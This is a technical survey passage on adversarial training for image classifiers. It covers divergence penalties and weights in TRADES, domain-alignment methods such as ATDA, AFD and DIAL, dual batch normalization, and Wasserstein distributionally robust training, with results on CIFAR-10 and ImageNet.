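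In knowledge distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one, the squared-error part of the loss has no effect because the larger model is fixed. Cui and colleagues change the loss so that this part stays active, and they add information about whole classes to make it less dependent on individual images. According to *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, training with this loss set a record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. However, a leaderboard entry reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the new loss contributed.

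### When a new divergence is only a new weight

When two distributions are close, all f-divergences with a smooth f are nearly proportional to one another. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) analyses this case for penalties on a model's predictions in general. For close distributions, JS is about a quarter of KL, and the squared Fisher–Rao distance (which isn't itself an f-divergence) is about twice KL. Replacing KL with JS therefore has about the same effect as dividing β by four when the predictions change little. The choice of divergence matters beyond this scaling only when the predictions are further apart.

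Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use the same approximation to design attacks. For a small perturbation δ,

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ,

where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇ log pₖ(x) ∇ log pₖ(x)ᵀ over the classes k, weighted by their probabilities. Among perturbations of a given Euclidean length, this is largest along the leading eigenvector of F(x). One of their two methods computes that direction and changes each pixel by ε according to its sign. The other maximises the sum of cross-entropy and KL. Both then train with ordinary cross-entropy on the natural and perturbed images, so the divergence influences which perturbations the model sees but isn't a penalty as in TRADES.

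The approximation can be poor for large changes. If the scores change linearly with the input, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.226 when the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), and 0.02 instead of 0.685 when it moves from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.5). F(x) is therefore unreliable for estimating how far an attack can move a confident prediction.

### Does the choice or the weight matter more?

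Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the effect of β by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacking it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The first increases help most, and from 3 to 5 the model loses about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

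The best weight also depends on the attack. On a larger network, β = 6 gave higher accuracy than β = 1 under PGD (56.61% against 49.14%) but lower accuracy under a C&W attack (81.24% against 84.03%). The C&W attack lowered accuracy by less than five points in both cases, so the model with the higher clean accuracy remained more accurate.

The next table compares KL with its alternatives as the penalty in TRADES, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Each pair uses the same network and dataset, and all robust accuracies are five-run averages under AutoAttack.

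| Source | Dataset | Penalty and weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | KL, 6 | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Squared error, 6 | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | KL, 6 | 85.84% | 50.47% |
| Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Squared Fisher–Rao, 12 | 85.98% | 51.45% |
| Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | KL, 6 | 59.62% | 25.89% |
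| Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Squared Fisher–Rao, 12 | 61.03% | 26.42% |

The alternatives raise robust accuracy by at most one point and clean accuracy by at most two, and these comparisons differ in more than the divergence. Pang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for squared error and a different rule for choosing the final model. For small changes around (0.9, 0.1), squared error is a little over a third as large as KL, so the same β gives a weaker penalty. A weaker penalty would explain the higher clean accuracy, but not why robust accuracy didn't drop.

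In the Fisher–Rao comparison, the new penalty is instead about four times as strong as the KL penalty for small changes, because the new divergence is about twice KL and its weight is doubled from 6 to 12. Picot and colleagues chose the 12 from their own CIFAR-10 experiments but took the 6 from the original paper. A stronger penalty would normally lower clean accuracy, but here it rose slightly, so the new divergence may have some benefit of its own.

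That benefit is no larger than the effect of ordinary training settings. When Picot and colleagues retrained TRADES, which uses the KL penalty, for a second comparison on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 84.79%. Its robust accuracy was 52.12%, which is 1.65 points higher than in the first comparison and above the Fisher–Rao result of 51.45%.

Training settings may also explain much of the original advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES and 47.04% for an earlier adversarially trained model. When Pang and colleagues trained both methods with KL on a smaller network, the difference under AutoAttack was only 0.75 points, and clean accuracy was one point lower for TRADES.

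Over the full range of β, the weight therefore matters more than the choice of divergence, but near the usual values their effects are similar in size. *SORA* uses KL with β = 6 for its TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10. The best weight can change with the amount of data, however. With squared error, a larger network and a million generated training images, Pang and colleagues found that lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and barely changed robust accuracy, from 60.78% to 60.89%.

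Comparing two divergences at a single loss weight can't show which is better, because each divergence has its own scale. A fairer test would train models at many loss weights for each divergence and check which divergence gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

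## Training features on which natural and adversarial data look alike

A developer can treat natural and adversarial data as two domains, or sources of inputs that share the same labels, and train the network so that an input's domain can't be identified from the network's features. This idea comes from domain adaptation, which adapts models to data from a different source than their training data. It differs from a prediction penalty, which compares each natural input with its own perturbed copy. Early results from training on shared features looked much weaker under stronger attacks, and other researchers did the opposite and processed the two domains separately.

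### The difference that a classifier can detect

Let H be a set of yes-or-no classifiers. The H-divergence between two distributions P and Q is

d_H(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|, over all h in H.

If H contains every possible classifier, this is twice the total variation. With a smaller H, it leaves out any difference that no classifier in H can detect.

To estimate the H-divergence, a developer trains a domain classifier to distinguish natural from adversarial features and measures its error rate e on new inputs, half natural and half adversarial. The estimate is 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier guesses at random (e = 0.5), 1.6 when e = 0.1, and 2 when the classifier makes no errors.

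The divergence depends on which classifiers H contains. Suppose all natural features are at 0, while half the adversarial features are at −1 and half at 1. If H contains only classifiers with a single threshold, the lowest possible error is 25% and the divergence is 1. If H also contains a classifier that checks whether the feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, that classifier makes no errors, so the divergence is 2.

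Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, apply a bound that Ben-David and colleagues had proved for domain adaptation:

adversarial error ≤ natural error + ½ d_HΔH + c.

Here H is the set of two-class label classifiers, and HΔH contains, for each pair of classifiers in H, the classifier that outputs "yes" exactly where the two give different labels. If H consists of single thresholds, HΔH includes the interval from the example. The constant c is the lowest sum of natural and adversarial error that a single classifier in H can reach.

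The proof compares a classifier h with the classifier h* that reaches this lowest sum:

1. On adversarial data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher on adversarial data than on natural data.
3. On natural data, the disagreement rate is at most the error of h plus the error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming c.

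With a natural error of 15% and a domain classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is 95% plus c, which is almost useless. If training raises the domain classifier's error to 45%, the bound falls to 25% plus c.

However, this calculation treats the estimate as if it were the true divergence. As with total variation, a trained classifier gives only a lower limit, whereas the bound needs an upper one. The constant c is also constant only while the features stay fixed, and training that changes the features can increase it. (Zhang and colleagues avoid the constant in their analysis of DDAD by assuming that an attack never changes an input's true label.)

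### Matching means and covariances

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted to train models on FGSM, a single-step attack that takes little compute, and still have them withstand stronger attacks. Models trained on FGSM tend to overfit to it. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, one such model classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly but only 7.4% of PGD images with the same perturbation budget.

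Their method, adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA), treats the FGSM images as a small and unrepresentative sample of the adversarial domain. It compares the two domains in the logits, the class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack each natural image with FGSM, using the label the model predicts instead of the true one, so that the perturbation doesn't give away the correct answer.
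2. Measure the difference between the average logits of the natural and adversarial images.
3. Measure the difference between the covariance matrices of the two sets of logits.
4. Compute a penalty that is larger when an image's logits lie far from the centre of its own class and close to the centres of other classes.
5. Add these three terms, each with a weight of 1/3, to the classification loss on both sets of images, and update the network.

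The paper calls the difference in step 2 MMD, but this difference compares only means, as MMD does with a linear kernel. If the logits in each domain followed a Gaussian distribution, as the paper assumes, matching their means and covariances would make the two distributions identical. But the logits of a ten-class problem tend to form ten clusters, so the distributions can still differ when their means and covariances match. The network can also reduce the differences in mean and covariance by shrinking all its logits, which doesn't bring the domains closer relative to their spread.

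On Fashion-MNIST, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 68.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 49.5% to 58.1%. Most of the improvement came from matching means and covariances. Song and colleagues added the same penalties to training on PGD examples, which raised accuracy from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by a percentage point on Fashion-MNIST.

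Their measurements also show that a model can classify adversarial images well without aligning the natural and adversarial domains. The MMD between natural and FGSM logits was 5.35 for the FGSM-trained model, which classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly, and 2.17 for an undefended model, which classified only 8.3% correctly. Different logit scales may explain part of this difference in MMD.

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, later compared ATDA with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, twice the original budget. Under AutoAttack, ATDA's accuracy was 40.08%, compared with 51.52% for ordinary adversarial training. Some of the difference may come from the training attack, because Song and colleagues designed ATDA mainly for FGSM.

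### Training against a domain classifier

Instead of choosing which statistics to match, a developer can let a domain classifier find the differences and train the features to remove them. Bashivan and colleagues call their version adversarial feature desensitization (AFD). It has a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier, and makes three updates for each batch:

1. Update the feature extractor and the label classifier to label natural images correctly.
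2. Update the domain classifier to distinguish natural from adversarial features.
3. Update the feature extractor so that the domain classifier mistakes adversarial features for natural ones.

The label classifier never trains on adversarial images, so it can classify them correctly only if the third update moves their features to where the features of natural images of the same class lie.

This is the same contest as in a GAN, with the feature extractor in place of the image generator. Bashivan and colleagues tried both the standard GAN loss and the Wasserstein loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 44.35% with the standard loss and 59.38% with the Wasserstein loss. They suggest that the difference is partly because the standard loss gives the feature extractor almost no gradient once the domain classifier becomes too good, the same problem that Jensen–Shannon divergence has when distributions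 barely overlap.

AFD's accuracy of 59.38% under PGD was six points higher than that of TRADES, but under AutoAttack AFD scored 37.33% and TRADES 43.48%. AFD's accuracy therefore fell by 22 points between the two attacks, compared with 10 for TRADES. Such a large drop usually means that PGD missed many adversarial images.

Bashivan and colleagues argue that AFD should generalize better than ordinary adversarial training because it minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial error rather than a lower bound. But like adversarial training, AFD relies on an approximate attack, and its domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so the upper bound on the error isn't guaranteed in practice.

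AFD also compressed the features heavily. On CIFAR-10, nine dimensions accounted for 99% of their variance. Nine dimensions are just enough to place ten class centres at equal distances from one another, so the features may have kept little information besides the class. Penalizing the distance between each image's natural and adversarial features worked less well. On MNIST, it gave a robust accuracy of about 80% and little protection against stronger attacks.

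Domain-invariant adversarial learning (DIAL), the method of Levi and colleagues, trains the label classifier on both domains. Its loss is

natural loss + λ × robust loss − r × domain loss,

where the domain loss is the domain classifier's cross-entropy. The robust loss is either cross-entropy on the adversarial images or a KL penalty like the one in TRADES.

DIAL trains the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss and the feature extractor to increase it, which makes the domains harder to separate. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the classifier lets DIAL do both in one pass. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. The weight r starts small and grows during training.

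Setting r to zero turns the KL version into TRADES, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the domain classifier. On CIFAR-10, the domain classifier raised clean accuracy by 0.33 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.87 points. The cross-entropy version reached a clean accuracy of 89.59%, compared with 85.10% for ordinary adversarial training. The domain classifier accounts for only 1.82 of those 4.49 points, and the rest presumably comes from including natural images in the loss. This version was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, at 49.85% compared with 51.52%.

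The table compares each alignment method with a baseline from the same experiment, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Baseline | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATDA | 76.91% | 40.08% | Adversarial training | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| AFD, Wasserstein | 85.95% | 37.33% | TRADES | 81.94% | 43.48% |
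| DIAL, KL | 85.25% | 53.75% | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Of the three methods, only DIAL beats its baseline on robust accuracy, by 0.67 points. This is more than the variation between runs, which Levi and colleagues put below 0.2 points, but it's a small gain for a method that adds a second network and another weight to tune.

### Matching class by class

Natural and adversarial features can have the same overall distribution even when the features of each class don't match. Suppose half the images show dogs, with features at 0, and half show cats, with features at 1. If an attack swaps these features, as in the earlier toy example, the divergence is zero, but a classifier that labels every natural image correctly will mislabel every adversarial one. The bound from domain adaptation still holds, because c is 1.

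Matching each class separately solves this. If natural and adversarial dogs have the same distribution of features, and natural and adversarial cats do too, then every label classifier has the same error rate on both domains. If the match isn't perfect, the adversarial error exceeds the natural error by at most the total variation between the natural and adversarial features of each class, averaged over the classes. This average is 1 in the example.

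Song and colleagues recognised the problem and added the penalty in step 4 to keep images of the same class together. AFD gives the domain classifier the true label along with the features, so the classifier compares natural images of dogs with adversarial images of dogs. This is difficult in ordinary domain adaptation because the new domain often has no labels. Here the developer makes the adversarial images from labelled natural ones, and so knows their labels.

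The need for class-by-class matching is less clear in practice. Song and colleagues found that their class penalty didn't help consistently across datasets, and that the full method was only slightly better than matching means and covariances alone. DIAL's domain classifier doesn't use class labels. This probably works because the robust loss already penalizes the network for mapping adversarial images of dogs to features it classifies as cats. Mixing up classes is a greater risk for a method like AFD, whose label classifier trains only on natural images.

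### Keeping the domains apart

Batch normalization, a standard part of image classifiers, gives the developer a way to treat the domains separately. For each channel of a layer, it replaces an activation x with

γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch of images. The network learns γ and β, the affine parameters. In use, it replaces μ and σ with averages recorded during training.

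If a batch mixes two domains, its mean and standard deviation may fit neither. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, but a mean of 0 for natural images and 2 for adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting that mean and dividing by that standard deviation gives natural images an average of −0.71 and adversarial images an average of 0.71. With separate statistics for each domain, both would average 0.

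In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a large network on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Training on natural and adversarial images together gave 20.9% accuracy under PGD with 2,000 steps, while training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2%. Their explanation, the two-domain hypothesis, is that natural and adversarial images come from different domains and that a single set of normalization statistics can't describe the mixture.

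They then kept both kinds of image but gave each its own batch normalization layers. With the adversarial layers, the network reached 38.3% accuracy under attack. With the natural layers, it reached 79.3% on natural images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained on natural images alone. But someone using the network doesn't know which inputs are adversarial, and has to choose one set of layers for all inputs.

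In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues used the same design to improve accuracy on natural images. Their method, AdvProp, trains on natural images with the main normalization layers, and both generates and trains on adversarial images with an auxiliary set. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder variants of the dataset, at 6.5 points on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and similar damage) and 7.0 on ImageNet-A. A larger network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra training data. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the experiment with the smaller ResNet-50 and found similar gains, including 0.8 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-C.

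### Do separate statistics explain the gain?

A second set of normalization layers gives each domain its own statistics and affine parameters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the two effects by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with domain-specific statistics or domain-specific affine parameters, but not both. The table gives their results with the adversarial layers switched on, and robust accuracy is again under AutoAttack.

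| What the domains have separately | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Statistics and affine parameters | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Affine parameters only | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |

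At a perturbation budget of 16/255, separate affine parameters are enough for robustness, but separate statistics aren't. At 8/255, either change gives most of the robustness, and separate statistics give higher clean accuracy. The paper's argument that statistics are unimportant is therefore much stronger at 16/255.

When the network used its natural layers instead, robust accuracy was 0.10% at 8/255. A network that uses only its natural layers, as AdvProp does, may therefore gain accuracy on ordinary photographs without resisting attacks.

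Xie and Yuille supported their hypothesis with a plot in which the natural and adversarial statistics differed clearly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the natural and adversarial data had passed through different affine parameters in the earlier layers, which changes the activations. When they used the same affine parameters for both, the difference nearly vanished. They also replaced the statistics in a trained network's adversarial layers with ones computed from natural images. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 46.19% to 46.55%.

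They also found that, at 16/255, adversarial images changed the normalization statistics no more than random noise of the same size did. The noise reduced accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack reduced it to zero. They conclude that the gap between the domains is smaller than many people expect. But their measure covers only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. As with Wasserstein distances between pixels, two distributions can be close by this measure and still be easy to tell apart. The result is evidence against the normalization explanation, but it doesn't show that natural and adversarial data have nearly the same distribution.

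Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the network is learning two conflicting tasks, accuracy on natural images and robustness. They tested this by sharing all the normalization layers and giving each kind of image its own final layer. At 16/255, the adversarial branch reached 16.50% robust accuracy, most of what separate normalization achieves. They also kept a single network with shared normalization and added a KL penalty between its predictions on natural and adversarial images. Robust accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, and clean accuracy was 68.86%, compared with 61.84% for separate normalization. So the network could handle the mixed data without separate layers once the loss discouraged it from treating the two kinds of image differently.

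### Modelling the statistics of adversarial features

A more recent method combines alignment with separate normalization. Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*, argue that training on one adversarial version of each image leads to overfitting, because many other versions lie nearby. Generating more of them would be slow, so the method estimates how they vary:

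1. Attack an image with PGD, and keep the intermediate images from the last five steps before the final one. Do the same for the three previous passes through the training data, which gives 15 older versions.
2. For each version, compute the mean and standard deviation of every feature channel, and measure how much these vary among the 15.
3. Take the features of the final adversarial image, and randomly shift and rescale each channel by amounts that match this variation.
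4. Move the natural image one step in the direction that makes the classifier more accurate, and vary its features in the same way.
5. Penalize the KL divergence between the predictions for the two sets of features.

For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and these typically vary by 0.3 and 0.1. One random draw might raise the mean to 2.3 and lower the standard deviation to 0.9. An activation of 3, which is one standard deviation above the original mean, would then become 2.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.2.

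Step 4 gives the adversarial image a better target than the natural image, which the network may itself misclassify. The method also fits a Gaussian to the features of each image and penalizes the KL divergence between the improved and adversarial versions, and it matches the gradients of the loss at the two images. (The paper's formula for the total loss counts the prediction penalty twice and leaves out the Gaussian one, presumably by mistake.)

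To support the Gaussian model, Dong and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 image 1,000 times and found that the features passed a normality test in 97.4% of cases. But the test covers how features vary between attacks on the same image, while the fitted Gaussian describes how they vary between positions within one image. The covariance matrix may also be a problem, because the last feature maps of ResNet-18 typically have 512 channels but only 16 positions for a CIFAR-10 image. A full covariance matrix estimated from so few positions has no inverse, and the KL formula needs one. At that layer, the method would have to use only the variances or add a correction.

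On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, the method had a clean accuracy of 86.78% and a robust accuracy of 51.94% under AutoAttack. TRADES had 82.45% and 48.88%, and the most robust of the other methods tested had 83.46% and 50.29%. The method also ranked first on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, with a lead of 0.7 to 2.1 points in robust accuracy. These gains come from the whole combination, so they don't show how much modelling the statistics contributes.

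The network uses separate normalization layers for natural and adversarial data during training, but only the natural ones afterwards. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the natural layers gave almost no robustness. They may work here because the penalties keep the two branches' predictions close, whereas the natural branch in the earlier experiments had only learned to label natural images.

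## Adversarial training as a worst case over nearby distributions

Adversarial training attacks each training input separately, but the loss it minimises equals the worst average loss over all distributions within W∞ distance ε of the natural one. Replacing W∞ with another distance gives new training methods, some with guarantees. A related transport calculation gives the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve.

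### Why the two problems are the same

Let P be the natural distribution of labelled inputs. The claim is that

average of max ℓ(f(x′), y), over x′ in the ε-ball around x, for (x, y) drawn from P

equals

max of the average of ℓ(f(x), y) for (x, y) drawn from Q, over all Q within W∞ distance ε of P.

In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) prove that the adversarial risk under attacks with budget ε equals the worst-case risk over distributions within W∞ distance ε of P. The worst-case risk is at least as large as the adversarial risk because every such attack produces a distribution in that set.

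Conversely, for any Q in the set, some transport plan turns P into Q without moving any mass further than ε. The plan sends each input x to one or more points in the ε-ball around x. The average loss at those points can't exceed the largest loss in the ball, so the expected loss under Q is no higher than under the best attack.

The labels have to stay fixed. If the distance compared only inputs, an adversary could swap the labels of dogs and cats without increasing the distance, and make every correct answer wrong. Pydi and Jog compare the distributions class by class, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) uses a transport distance that becomes infinite if any label changes.

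The supremum of the loss over a ball may not be attained at any point, and it may not be measurable as a function of x, in which case its average is undefined. Earlier proofs assumed that a measurable map always finds the worst point. Pydi and Jog drop this assumption by letting the attacker use random rules and taking the supremum over them. Their proof requires a measurable, non-negative loss and inputs from a separable Hilbert space, such as the space of ordinary pixel vectors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a version for any norm on such vectors.

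The result is also useful when someone has tampered with the training data. If an attacker moved each training input by at most ε and left the labels unchanged, the original distribution lies within W∞ distance ε of the altered one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this to show that adversarial training on the altered data minimises an upper bound on the natural loss for the original data.

In practice, the set is centred on a finite training sample rather than on P. It can contain P only if every natural input has a training input within ε, which is unrealistic for images. In the isotropic Gaussian example from earlier sections, two natural inputs are about 19.6 apart, while a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has length 1.74. Low adversarial loss on the training set therefore doesn't guarantee low adversarial loss on new inputs.

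A KL ball around a training sample, by contrast, contains only reweighted versions of that sample. It excludes perturbed images because any new image makes the divergence infinite. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein balls, but no strong link for φ-divergences such as KL.

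### When the budget is an average

Minimising the worst loss over a set of distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Most Wasserstein DRO uses W1 or W2, which limit an average of the distances that inputs move instead of the longest distance, so an attacker can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few very far.

Suppose the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a W1 budget of 8/255, the attacker can replace about one image in 32 with any other image. With a W2 budget of 8/255, which limits the average squared distance, the attacker can replace about one in 1,000.

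The attacker does better by spending the budget on inputs that are easy to flip. Suppose a classifier labels everything correctly, and a fifth of the data lies at each of the distances 0.5ε, ε, 2ε, 4ε and 8ε from the decision boundary. If an input counts as wrong once it reaches the boundary, the worst cases are:

| Distance with budget ε | Inputs the attacker flips | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
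| W∞ | All at 0.5ε and ε | 40% |
| W2 | The same, and 94% of those at 2ε | 59% |
| W1 | All at 0.5ε, ε and 2ε, and 37.5% of those at 4ε | 67.5% |

For every classifier, the worst-case loss over a W1 ball is at least as high as over a W2 ball of the same radius, which in turn is at least as high as over a W∞ ball, because each ball contains the next. A classifier that is robust over a W1 or W2 ball of radius ε is therefore also robust to ordinary attacks with the same ε, but it must also withstand changes that may turn one object into another.

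### Charging the attacker for distance

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks impossible for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual form that turns the problem back into a separate search for each input. Let c(x′, x) be the cost of moving x to x′, and let ρ be the largest average cost allowed. The worst average loss is then

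min of [ γρ + average of φ_γ(x, y) ], over all γ ≥ 0,

where

φ_γ(x, y) = max of [ ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ c(x′, x) ], over all x′.

γ is the attacker's penalty per unit of transport cost. If we measure distances in units of ε, the W1 row of the table has ρ = 1. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1/4, flipping an input at distance d gives a net gain of 1 − d/4, so the attacker benefits only from flipping inputs closer than 4. The net gain averages 0.425 over all inputs, and adding γρ = 0.25 gives 0.675, the same 67.5% as before.

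For a deep network, Sinha and colleagues don't try to solve the problem for a chosen ρ. They fix the price γ and minimise the average of φ_γ. Their usual cost is the squared Euclidean distance, and a training step works as follows:

1. Take a natural input with its label.
2. Starting from that input, use gradient ascent to increase the loss minus γ times the squared distance. The experiments use 15 steps.
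3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss at the resulting input and update the model's parameters.

A single input can move any distance, but the penalty grows with the square of that distance. If the loss rises linearly with slope g, the attacker moves the input by g/(2γ) and φ_γ exceeds the natural loss by g²/(4γ). At γ = 2, an input with slope 1 moves 0.25 and one with slope 4 moves 1. Training therefore puts the most emphasis on inputs where the loss is steep. In experiments on MNIST, the method reduced the gradients near natural inputs.

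Step 2 is easy only if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the penalty weight is high enough. The subtracted penalty must curve downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards. The objective then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. If the loss grows like u² with distance u and the penalty is only 0.5u², the objective keeps increasing with distance and has no peak.

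Standard networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which have a kink at zero, so their loss isn't smooth. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and they use smooth exponential linear units (ELUs) instead. They also prove that if the loss is smooth and the penalty on perturbations is high enough, training converges towards a point where the gradient of the robust objective is zero. As with ordinary training of deep networks, the model at that point may not be the best one. Training takes 5–10 times as long as it does without attacks, about the same as other adversarial training.

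### What the certificate guarantees

The dual form also gives an upper bound on the worst loss for data outside the training set. With high probability, for every model in the class, every ρ and every γ at once,

worst average loss within cost ρ of P ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ on the training set + sampling error.

The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs, but grows with the complexity of the model class. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations found on the training set at that γ, because the first two terms then equal the worst loss on the training set.

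The certificate's limit on the loss also limits the error rate. When a classifier gives the wrong answer, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most ½, so its cross-entropy loss on that example is at least log 2, or 0.693. A certified loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees an error rate below 29%.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too loose for security-critical uses. Their plots of the certificate leave out the sampling error, so the close match on MNIST doesn't demonstrate a usable guarantee for new data. A defender can avoid the sampling error by applying the dual form directly to a labelled test set, but the guarantee then covers only those test inputs.

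The bound also requires the true maximum in φ_γ, but gradient ascent may stop below it. On MNIST, the objective had the required curvature for 98% of the training data at the chosen γ. For the other 2%, the computed value may be too low.

All the MNIST models in the comparison kept at least 99% clean accuracy but differed in their robustness to attacks. When perturbations were imperceptible, the penalised method matched or beat adversarial training with FGSM and PGD, even under max-norm attacks, although it was trained with Euclidean distance. With large perturbation budgets it did worse than the other methods. A large budget corresponds to a small penalty γ, at which the objective no longer has a single peak and the method is a heuristic like the others.

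### Later Wasserstein training methods

TRADES also minimises a worst case over a W∞ ball. Its loss depends on the natural input x, the label y and the perturbed input x′, and the earlier proof applies word for word if one treats the pair (x, y) as an extended label that the attacker can't change. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) credits a 2022 framework with unifying PGD training, TRADES and MART in terms of Wasserstein DRO.

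The 2025 paper builds its own training methods on attacks that Bai and colleagues devised in 2023 for Wasserstein budgets. For small budgets, one can see how such an attack should divide its effort. If the loss is roughly linear around each input, inserting g²/(4γ) into the dual form and choosing the best γ gives a worst increase of

ε × √(average of g²)

for a W2 ball. Suppose nine inputs have slope 1 and a tenth has slope 10. The increase is 3.3ε, and the attacker moves the steep input by about 3ε and each of the others by 0.3ε. An ordinary attack moves all ten by ε and raises the average loss by only 1.9ε.

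But a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors. An attacker with a budget shared across inputs may use much of it to raise the loss on inputs that are already misclassified. In an ordinary attack, each input has its own budget, so changing one input doesn't reduce the budget for the others. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) therefore studies how much probability mass an attacker can move to misclassified inputs, as in the table above, instead of how far the attacker can raise a training loss.

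*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) restricts the attack to maps that produce the perturbed distribution with the smallest total squared distance. Under such a map, exchanging destinations between points can't reduce the total. For example, moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives a total of 9 + 1 = 10, while moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 produces the same distribution with a total of 8, so the first plan isn't optimal. The paper's attack is the gradient of a network that is convex in its input, which guarantees this property. The paper reports tests on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, but the highest robust accuracy isn't its goal.

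In all these methods the attacker maximises the loss, and the distance only limits or penalises the attack. An attack that maximised the distance between the natural and perturbed features could miss the changes that cause errors. Suppose half the features are at 0 with label −1, half at 1 with label +1, and the classifier's threshold is ½. Moving 0 to −1 and 1 to 2 gives a W1 distance of 1 and causes no errors. Swapping 0 and 1, as in the earlier toy example, gives a distance of zero but misclassifies every point. A model trained on the first attack would learn nothing about the second, so a large discrepancy is a poor training target by itself.

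### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

No training method can remove all adversarial errors if the classes are too close together. If a 3 and a 7 lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Every classifier then gets at least one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into an exact lower bound on adversarial error for two classes.

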